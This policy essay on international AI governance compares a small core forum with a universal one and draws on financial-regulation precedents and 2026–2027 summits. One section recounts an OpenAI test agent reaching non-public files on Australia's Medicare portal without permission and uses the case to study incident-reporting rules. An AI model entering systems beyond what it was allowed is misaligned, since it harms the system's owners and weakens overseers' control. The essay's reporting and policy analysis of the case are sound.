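Supporters can fairly answer that dividing the work can be useful despite overlap. National governments keep health and finance in separate ministries even though every hospital needs a budget. Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, makes a good case for some specialisation. He argues that participants who mean different things by "safety" raise valid concerns without engaging with each other's, and that narrower groups would agree more easily. But his argument supports separate agendas, not exclusive membership. He would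 divide the work by kind of risk and stage of development, keep a balanced mix of stakeholders in each group, and send the results back to the broad discussion.

A workable rule might have the core forum decide what developers must do before they release an advanced model, and the wide forum decide how people may use it afterwards. The core forum would then handle testing for sycophancy, and the wide forum would handle age limits. On surveillance, the core forum would decide what a model refuses to do, and the wide forum would decide what the police may ask of it. The rule works less well for concentration of power, because it would let the core forum decide who may build the most capable models, which is the question on which its members have most to gain.

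### What the UN consultation ranked first

In the UN's consultation before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the UN announcement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). This is some evidence on whether a wide forum would neglect safety because most of its participants care more about development, as advocates of a separate forum tend to assume.

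The ranking is less informative than it sounds. The consultation form, which appears in the OECD's submission (2026), asked respondents to choose up to four of seven themes as priorities for urgent action. The theme that a group "ranked first" was therefore probably the one that more of its members chose than any other. If 90 out of 100 governments chose capacity-building and 85 chose safety, capacity-building would come first even though most of those 90 had also chosen safety. The UN's announcement gives the order without percentages, so the gap could be tiny or very large.

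The theme, in full "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", was also broad, and respondents understood it in different ways. CFG treated it as covering its other choices. CCIA (2026), an American technology industry association, appears to have chosen it while opposing overly prescriptive regulation. Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, wanted human accountability for AI and control over it but "no nonsense" about AI itself as an existential threat. Somebody who chose safety might have been thinking of a biased loan decision, a faulty medical device or an AI agent that escapes its developers. The ranking shows that many people in the wide process care about safety in some sense, but not how many of them would put advanced AI first.

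The Dialogue also gave safety a fair share of its time. The recording of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, runs for almost three hours. But none of the four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs identified is specifically about the safety of advanced AI. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the four are AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. EJIL: Talk! adds that governments said little in their statements about where countries could work to stop AI from endangering peace and security, and that access to the technology was the theme most likely to lead to commitments.

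Participants in the wide forum therefore raised and discussed safety but agreed on little. One likely reason is that governments decide what the UN does and put capacity-building ahead of safety. Civil society sent the most submissions but has no vote. If so, the Dialogue is weak on safety less because it has too many kinds of participant than because most of them have no part in the decision. Inviting more countries would not change that, but giving researchers and civil society a larger role might. The evidence is suggestive at best, because respondents chose whether to write in, and people who worry about AI are more likely to do so.

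Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, offers another explanation. He thinks the speakers in Geneva agreed that AI needs governance but disagreed about its purpose, whereas the people who built the internet at least shared the aim of connecting every network. He also found the American and Chinese delegations reluctant to make collective commitments. A core forum would have both problems, since it would depend on the same two governments and they would still disagree about what governance is for.

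### Whether a broad forum includes people

Many objections to a core forum assume that a larger one would be more inclusive. The New Delhi summit is a good test of that assumption. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that it recorded 600,000 participants, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. It was also the first summit in the series open to people without an invitation.

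Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, welcomed this openness but pointed out that civil-society organisations had no place in the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the large technology companies attended. The summit also overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept other people away. Nelson raised these points on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled in a distant room for the last session of the last day.

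The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* is more favourable and reports that the group of people contributing to the conversation grew and became more diverse. The organisation and an Indian research centre had brought nearly 50 academics and civil-society leaders to the summit and held two full-day events there, so they had a reason to judge it kindly. Both accounts can be accurate, because a summit can give thousands of people somewhere to meet while a much smaller group still dominates the sessions that leaders attend.

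Ranking forums by number of participants can also give the opposite result from ranking them by number of countries. The UN Dialogue had just over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. That is about one for every 200 at New Delhi, but the Dialogue had delegations from roughly 45 more countries.

More than ten thousand people from about 170 countries took part in the ITU's AI summit in 2025, according to ITU's *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025), but Alanoca and Okolo report that almost half of the speakers came from technology companies. In 2026, the ITU helped to launch a commission of about 44 members. It has a wider geographical range than the memo's core track, with Rwanda, Namibia and Togo among its members, but Brookings describes it as pairing heads of state and government with UN agency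 chiefs and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft.

Cost also keeps people out of open meetings. In its *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation* (2026), MAP-AI told the UN that civil-society groups from the Global Majority, meaning most of the world outside Europe and North America, lack the funds to take part. The next summit is in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities, and many of their representatives will also need visas. The Global Network Initiative asks organisers to help with costs and visas. It also asks for a role in setting agendas and drafting texts, and for organisers to publish submissions and explain what difference they made.

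A small forum could meet most of these requests, and a large one would not necessarily do so. If a core forum paid for ten independent experts from Africa, Asia and Latin America to attend, and let them comment on a draft, they would have more influence than most of the visitors to New Delhi had. This would do much to answer the objection that a small group lacks outsiders' knowledge, but it would not answer the objection about consent, since nobody would have chosen the experts to represent anyone.

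Calls for openness also come from people who want different things from it. CCIA asked for industry to take part in the UN Dialogue "on equal footing with governments", which would give companies more standing than they need to supply information. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti, whose country will host the next summit, called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). The UN announced that its Dialogue corrects an imbalance in who shapes AI governance, but it has an institutional interest in being where governments meet.

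The Chinese government says the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, and its case against small clubs rests on the same premises as other critics' cases. But it also benefits from a universal forum, where it issues joint statements with a large bloc of developing countries. It has also founded its own organisation and opened a dialogue with Washington that no other country can join. These actions suggest that it objects mainly to clubs that exclude China.

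No plausible rule for choosing member countries would give a seat to groups such as the Global South Alliance. They too have something to gain, since they are asking for money as well as limits. But admitting a few more countries would not meet their objection, because they would still be outside even if their own governments joined the core forum.

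## How a core forum could answer to the wider one

Outsiders could have some influence over a core forum if it had to show them its drafts, answer their comments and explain its decisions. Small groups of mostly rich countries have written global rules before, on money laundering, banking and company tax. In each case, the countries initially left out later gained some opportunity to be heard, though usually less than they wanted.

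### Money laundering

The G7's leaders set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in 1989 to stop criminals from passing drug money through banks. It began with sixteen members (the G7 countries, eight others and the European Commission), the same number as the core track that Velasco and colleagues have in mind. Within a year it published forty recommendations, including that banks should identify their customers and report suspicious payments. It now has about forty members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

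Most of them did so through nine regional bodies, such as the one for eastern and southern Africa, which assess their own members against the FATF's rules. Delegates from these bodies attend the FATF's meetings and can comment on drafts, but the full members decide.

The FATF cannot legally compel anyone, so it publishes lists. In 2000 it named fifteen countries and territories as uncooperative, none of which was a member. Banks treat customers from a listed country as riskier, which makes trade and borrowing harder. Julia Morse, a political scientist who also signed the memo, argued in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) that this market pressure is a large part of why listed countries change their laws. Barbados, which had no vote on the FATF's rules, was on its "grey list" from 2020 to 2024.

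The FATF's 2022 review found that about three-quarters of countries had satisfactory laws but that many still struggled to make them effective. The rules also did some harm. Banks closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms to avoid trouble, and some governments used the recommendation on nonprofit organisations against their critics. Outsiders did get the FATF to narrow that recommendation, but not until 2016, fifteen years after the FATF adopted it. The FATF narrowed it again in 2023.

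### Banking

In 1974 the collapse of Herstatt, a German bank, left banks in other countries unpaid. Central bank governors from about a dozen rich countries responded by founding the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its 1988 accord required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted the accord. Most had no seat on the committee, but they wanted investors to see their banks as sound.

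The committee admitted China, India, Brazil and several other countries only in 2009, after a financial crisis that began in its founding countries. That same year, the G20's leaders created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to coordinate financial regulation more generally. It replaced a smaller forum that the G7 had set up. The FSB has six regional groups through which about 70 non-member countries can discuss its plans. A member and a non-member co-chair each group.

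The Basel Committee normally gives the public 90 days to comment on a draft standard, and publishes the comments unless commenters ask for confidentiality. This is a good rule, but banks have far more staff to write comments than their customers do. The committee's 2004 accord let large banks use their own models to calculate their required capital, as many had wanted. The committee restricted those models after the 2008 financial crisis. AI companies that set their own risk thresholds are in a similar position to those banks.

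Members of the Basel Committee also review each other's rules and publish the results. In 2014 the reviewers judged the EU, which includes several of the committee's founding members, "materially non-compliant" with the capital standards. The finding carried no penalty, but anyone could read it and question a European minister about it.

### Company tax

The OECD and the G20 began a project in 2013 to stop multinational companies from shifting profits to places with low taxes. Just over forty countries negotiated the first package of measures, finishing in 2015. A year later they opened the work to other countries and territories through the Inclusive Framework. New members would take part "on an equal footing", but they first had to accept the 2015 package and pay an annual fee. More than 140 countries and territories have joined.

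In October 2021, 136 of the framework's 140 members agreed on a 15% minimum tax for large multinationals and a new way to share out some of the tax on the very largest. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not join them. Many developing countries had found the talks too fast and technical for their small delegations, and expected little revenue from the agreement.

African governments then took the subject to the UN. In November 2023, 125 countries voted in committee to start work on a UN tax convention, and 48 voted against, including most OECD members. The United States walked out when the negotiations opened in February 2025, and the remaining governments have until 2027 to finish a text.

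The OECD's version has also met US opposition. The Trump administration rejected the 2021 deal on its first day in office. In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from central parts of the minimum tax, and the Inclusive Framework accepted a version of that exemption the following January. Seven governments had therefore settled the main point before the other members considered it, even though all members are supposed to take part on an equal footing.

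### Who presses whom

Of the precedents, the FATF had the most visible effect on outsiders, but its pressure ran in the wrong direction for AI. Its members wanted other countries to change their behaviour and could threaten their access to banks. With advanced AI, the dangerous activity mostly takes place inside the core countries, and the outsiders are the ones who want change. They have no comparable leverage, since a blacklist drawn up by countries such as Kenya or Barbados would not put serious pressure on the United States.

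Some of the method might still work if the lists named companies. If the wide forum published the names of developers that had failed to report incidents or admit evaluators, hospitals, insurers and government buyers could react much as banks do to the grey list, without any treaty. President Macron has suggested a stronger measure, in which governments would make market access conditional on the principles of the Paris Call, his office's appeal for AI safety, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

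The Basel Committee is closer to what a core forum would have to do, since its founders restricted their own banks first and others copied them. But any competent supervisor can calculate a bank's capital ratio, and AI has no equivalent measure yet. The founders were also political allies, and they worked without China for 35 years, which a forum on pacing AI could not do.

The tax talks are the best guide to how governments outside a core AI forum might react. Outside governments joined those talks in large numbers, found that the main choices had already been made, and went to the UN within a decade. Governments unhappy with a core AI forum could leave sooner because the UN Dialogue already exists. Admitting them only after the founders had written the first rules would encourage them to leave.

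### Rules for being held to account

Each of the forum's basic rules could give outsiders more influence or less, and each has a cost.

**Agenda.** If only members choose the topics, they can work quickly on what they know best, but they can also drop whatever becomes awkward, as the Paris summit dropped Seoul's thresholds. If the wide forum chooses, outsiders have influence, but a technical group might spend its meetings on subjects it knows less well. A workable compromise would let members set most of the agenda and let the wide forum add perhaps two items a year, which members would have to discuss and answer in writing. An unfinished item would stay on the agenda until members published their reasons for removing it. This would reverse the memo's arrangement, in which the core track's members influence the wide track.

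**Publication.** Members speak more freely in private, but outsiders need to see the forum's decisions to judge them. The forum could publish its agendas, draft rules and final decisions in full, with reasons, and withhold only technical details that would help attackers, such as those of an unrepaired flaw. Those details also need a release date, or the forum will start withholding information because it is embarrassing. The Paris Call would put non-sensitive test results in a public directory, according to Libnanews' *Sicurezza internazionale dell'AI* (2026), but the announcement gave no timetable and no penalty for non-compliance.

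A 90-day comment period, as at Basel, is reasonable for a lasting rule such as a testing standard, but far too long when a dangerous model is about to come out. In an emergency, members could act at once and take comments afterwards. The measure would lapse after 90 days unless they renewed it and replied to the main objections. To keep companies from writing most of the comments, the forum could pay universities and regional centres to respond. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, the UN already has a network of 27 AI centres in five regions. These could do for AI some of what regional bodies do for the FATF.

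Requiring new members to accept every existing rule protects hard-won bargains. But it also means countries must accept rules they had no chance to shape, which is what went wrong with international tax rules. A new member could instead accept the existing rules for now and have the right to demand a review of one of them within its first two years. The other members might change nothing, but they would have to defend the rule to the new member.

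Most of the professional staff of the Basel Committee's secretariat are on loan from its members' own agencies. This is cheap and brings in people who know the subject, but they may be reluctant to offend the agencies they will return to. Permanent staff would be more independent, but they would take longer to hire and their knowledge would go out of date sooner. Because AI is changing so fast, borrowed specialists are probably the better choice, as long as some of them come from non-member countries and the forum pays their salaries. At least one official should work for both forums, so that someone is responsible for carrying questions between them.

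A core forum's mandate could expire unless its members renew it. The FATF worked under fixed terms for thirty years, so ministers regularly had to decide whether it should continue, until they made its mandate permanent in 2019. A fixed term gives outsiders a date by which to make their case, but it also gives an unwilling member an easy way to end the forum, and good engineers may not want a job that might not last. A three-year term with a published review seems about right for a new body. Any inspections that members had agreed to would continue during a dispute over renewal. Velasco and colleagues argue that a mandate is stronger when the participating countries explicitly agree on it, and a renewal vote would require them to agree again.

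The wide forum could also have a veto over the core forum's decisions. This would come closest to consent, but neither the United States nor China would be likely to join on those terms, and a veto could block a restriction as easily as a reckless permission. A duty to answer is weaker but more achievable, though it works only if governments in the wide forum read the answers and are prepared to challenge bad ones.

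### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent in an internal test reached non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, the material included aggregate statistics and internal file names but no individual's private records. The case is useful because the warning came late in an incident that did little harm.

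Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the problem on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber intelligence, and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

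The delay lasted 92 days. OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. It attributed those 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts". The last nine days passed within the Australian government.

The table compares what happened with what three forums might have done. It assumes that both the core forum and the universal one require a company to notify the affected government within 72 hours of learning of an incident. No existing forum has such a rule.

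| Arrangement | Who would have been told, and when | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Services Australia on 10 September, the prime minister's office on 19 September | No international duty on anyone |
| US–China channel | Probably nobody | None that either government has announced |
| Sixteen-member core forum | Australia's contact officer by 15 August, the other members soon afterwards | OpenAI supplies technical details, and members check their own systems |
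| Universal forum | Australia by 15 August, all other governments in general terms once the portal was safe | The same for OpenAI, and other governments check what they can |

The US–China channel fails here because even the broadest trigger specialists have suggested covers only websites in those two countries. The US government could still have called the Australian government, but only if OpenAI had told US officials first.

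A sixteen-member forum would have done better, largely because Australia is on the memo's list. The warning would have arrived 26 days earlier, provided the members' definition of a serious incident covered this one. Services Australia rated its impact "low", so the definition would have had to be based on behaviour rather than harm. An AI agent had entered a government system without permission after failing to get what it was looking for from another agency, which is worth reporting even if the files turn out to be unimportant.

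The choice of contact also matters. If members had used their AI safety institutes, the right specialists would have known by mid-August, but the Australian institute does not run the Medicare portal and would have had to find the people who do. In September the information went the other way, reaching the institute only after a ministerial adviser asked in a text message whether anyone had told it. Every member would need one office that is staffed at weekends and knows whom to ring.

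If the portal had belonged to Barbados, which is not on the list, the forum's members could have learned of the incident before Barbados did. Mia Mottley, the country's prime minister, raised a similar case in November 2026, when she hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety with the UN. According to Berliner Zeitung, she said an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. A company's duty to warn affected governments would address part of her concern, provided it covered non-members too.

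A universal forum would not have that gap, but it could not safely send details of an unrepaired flaw to 193 governments. It would have to tell the affected country first and everyone else after the repair. Many governments would also struggle to use the warning. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* cites a World Bank count of about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. In a country with no such team, the warning may wait much longer than 36 hours.

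None of these rules would have shortened the first 54 days. They apply only once a company knows of an incident, so a company that rarely checks its records would have less to report. The forum would therefore also need to require companies to check the logs of risky tests within a set time, and only national law could punish a company for ignoring either duty. Australia may soon have such a law. The government planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of 2026, and its assistant minister Andrew Charlton said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right address, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. If several countries pass such laws, a forum could simplify reporting by agreeing on one deadline and one form.

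There was a smaller dispute over announcing the breach. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would do so before they were ready, and the agency's security chief wanted the company to promise to say nothing publicly without mutual agreement. A short delay for repairs is sensible, but an open-ended one would let a company and an embarrassed government agree to keep a breach secret.

### From New York to Geneva

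The first chance to connect a narrow discussion to a wide one comes in 2027, when the UN Dialogue meets in New York in May and the next AI summit follows in Geneva on 21 and 22 June. Governments missed a similar chance at New Delhi, only months before the Dialogue's first session. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) pointed out that their declaration did not mention the Dialogue or the UN's scientific panel.

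Switzerland plans a broad summit on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives it two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, leads the preparations. The main event is expected to cost about 6 million francs. Sponsors will pay part of this, and the government says they will not influence the agenda or the political results. It could make this assurance more credible by publishing the sponsors' names and how much each paid.

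The hosts of the 2027 Geneva summit will mainly invite ministers responsible for AI rather than heads of state and government, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* gives cost as the reason. Ministers who know the subject may get further on testing standards than leaders who have little time for it. They are less likely to be able to promise a limit on development, so it would be unfair to judge the summit by whether it produces one.

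Members of every group in the lower house of the Swiss parliament want more. The government opposed a first motion to use the summit to start talks on a binding agreement about severe AI risks, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Six days later it said it was willing to accept other motions, according to cash's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. Under these, it would work in Geneva towards internationally coordinated minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, and support a network for independent evaluation and verification. The lower house had yet to vote, and a Swiss motion binds the government only if both chambers pass it. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, has said that Switzerland will press for minimal international regulation.

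Minimum standards for extreme risks would bring back much of the work that governments dropped in Paris. Gerhard Andrey, a Green politician who backed the motions, went further in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt*, writing that Geneva could become for critical AI what Basel has been for banks, a place where the world negotiates rules for the greatest risks. Switzerland is unusually well placed to try this because it is outside the memo's core group but, as host, will have power over the agenda. It could insist on links to the wider forum that the core countries might not have offered.

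A timetable that used both meetings might look like this:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Switzerland publishes draft minimum standards and invites comments |
| 2 May | Comments close after 90 days |
| May, New York | The UN Dialogue discusses the draft and the main objections |
| Early June | Switzerland publishes a revised draft with replies |
| 21–22 June, Geneva | Ministers decide on the text and on who will continue the work |
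| 6 July | The hosts publish the decisions, the reasons and a list of unfinished items |

The timetable is tight, and it would fail if the Swiss government waited for both chambers before drafting. The Dialogue's co-chairs would also have to set aside time for somebody else's text, which they might refuse to do because the Dialogue is a UN process and the summit is not. But according to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, Rösti told the Dialogue's first session that Switzerland wanted to connect rule-making better with science and practical uses. Half a day in New York would be an inexpensive way to start. Delegations with little money would also save money in Geneva, because the summit runs back to back with the ITU's AI for Good conference, according to NDTV (2026).

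Someone must look after the unfinished items when a summit ends. Switzerland already plans to work with the United Arab Emirates, the next host, so the two governments could jointly employ a few people to keep the list. In *Building Momentum*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by several large technology companies, has promised to track the commitments made at every summit. Its tracker would be useful, but given who founded it, governments should keep their own record.

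At Bridgetown, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, and that later deadline may matter more than the summit. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted more openness about near misses as well as serious incidents. He did not propose a treaty, and he leaves office at the end of December 2026. The Berlin newspaper found no evidence of support from Washington or Beijing. But if Geneva produced a common incident form and a list of contacts, governments could adopt both in the framework, and countries outside any core forum would have the same form as those inside.

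### Signs of failure

Most of the ways this could go wrong would show up in public documents within a year or two.

One is that safety items leave the core agenda. Anyone can check this by comparing the list of unfinished work from one meeting with the agenda of the next. If an item such as a test standard or a risk threshold disappears without a published reason, the forum has repeated what happened between Seoul and Paris. Replacing an item with something vaguer, such as a risk threshold with "trustworthy AI", should count as a disappearance too.

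Attendance at the wide forum is just as easy to check. If core members send ministers to their own meetings but junior diplomats to the UN Dialogue, their written answers to outsiders will probably be perfunctory too. One absence means little, since a minister may be ill or a government may have fallen. It would be a bad sign if most core countries sent no minister to two sessions in a row, especially if those ministers had still attended a dinner with technology executives.

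Delays in publication can be measured in days. If the forum promises to publish its decisions within two weeks but takes two months, outsiders learn of a rule when companies are already following it, too late for their comments to change anything. Incident reports are also late if they stay secret long after engineers have repaired the flaw. The forum should publish its average delay, because otherwise members will blame each late document on special circumstances.

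Rival blocs might also copy the model. If China's new organisation set up its own closed safety group while the United States and its partners ran another, each with its own tests and incident rules, both could claim to be the core forum. The FATF's regional bodies are also copies in a sense, but they helped because they used the same standards. The main risk is that the rival groups will not accept each other's test results or pass on each other's warnings. The core forum will have worsened the division it was meant to reduce if a developer has to satisfy two incompatible sets of tests, or if a government must pick one bloc to hear about incidents at all.
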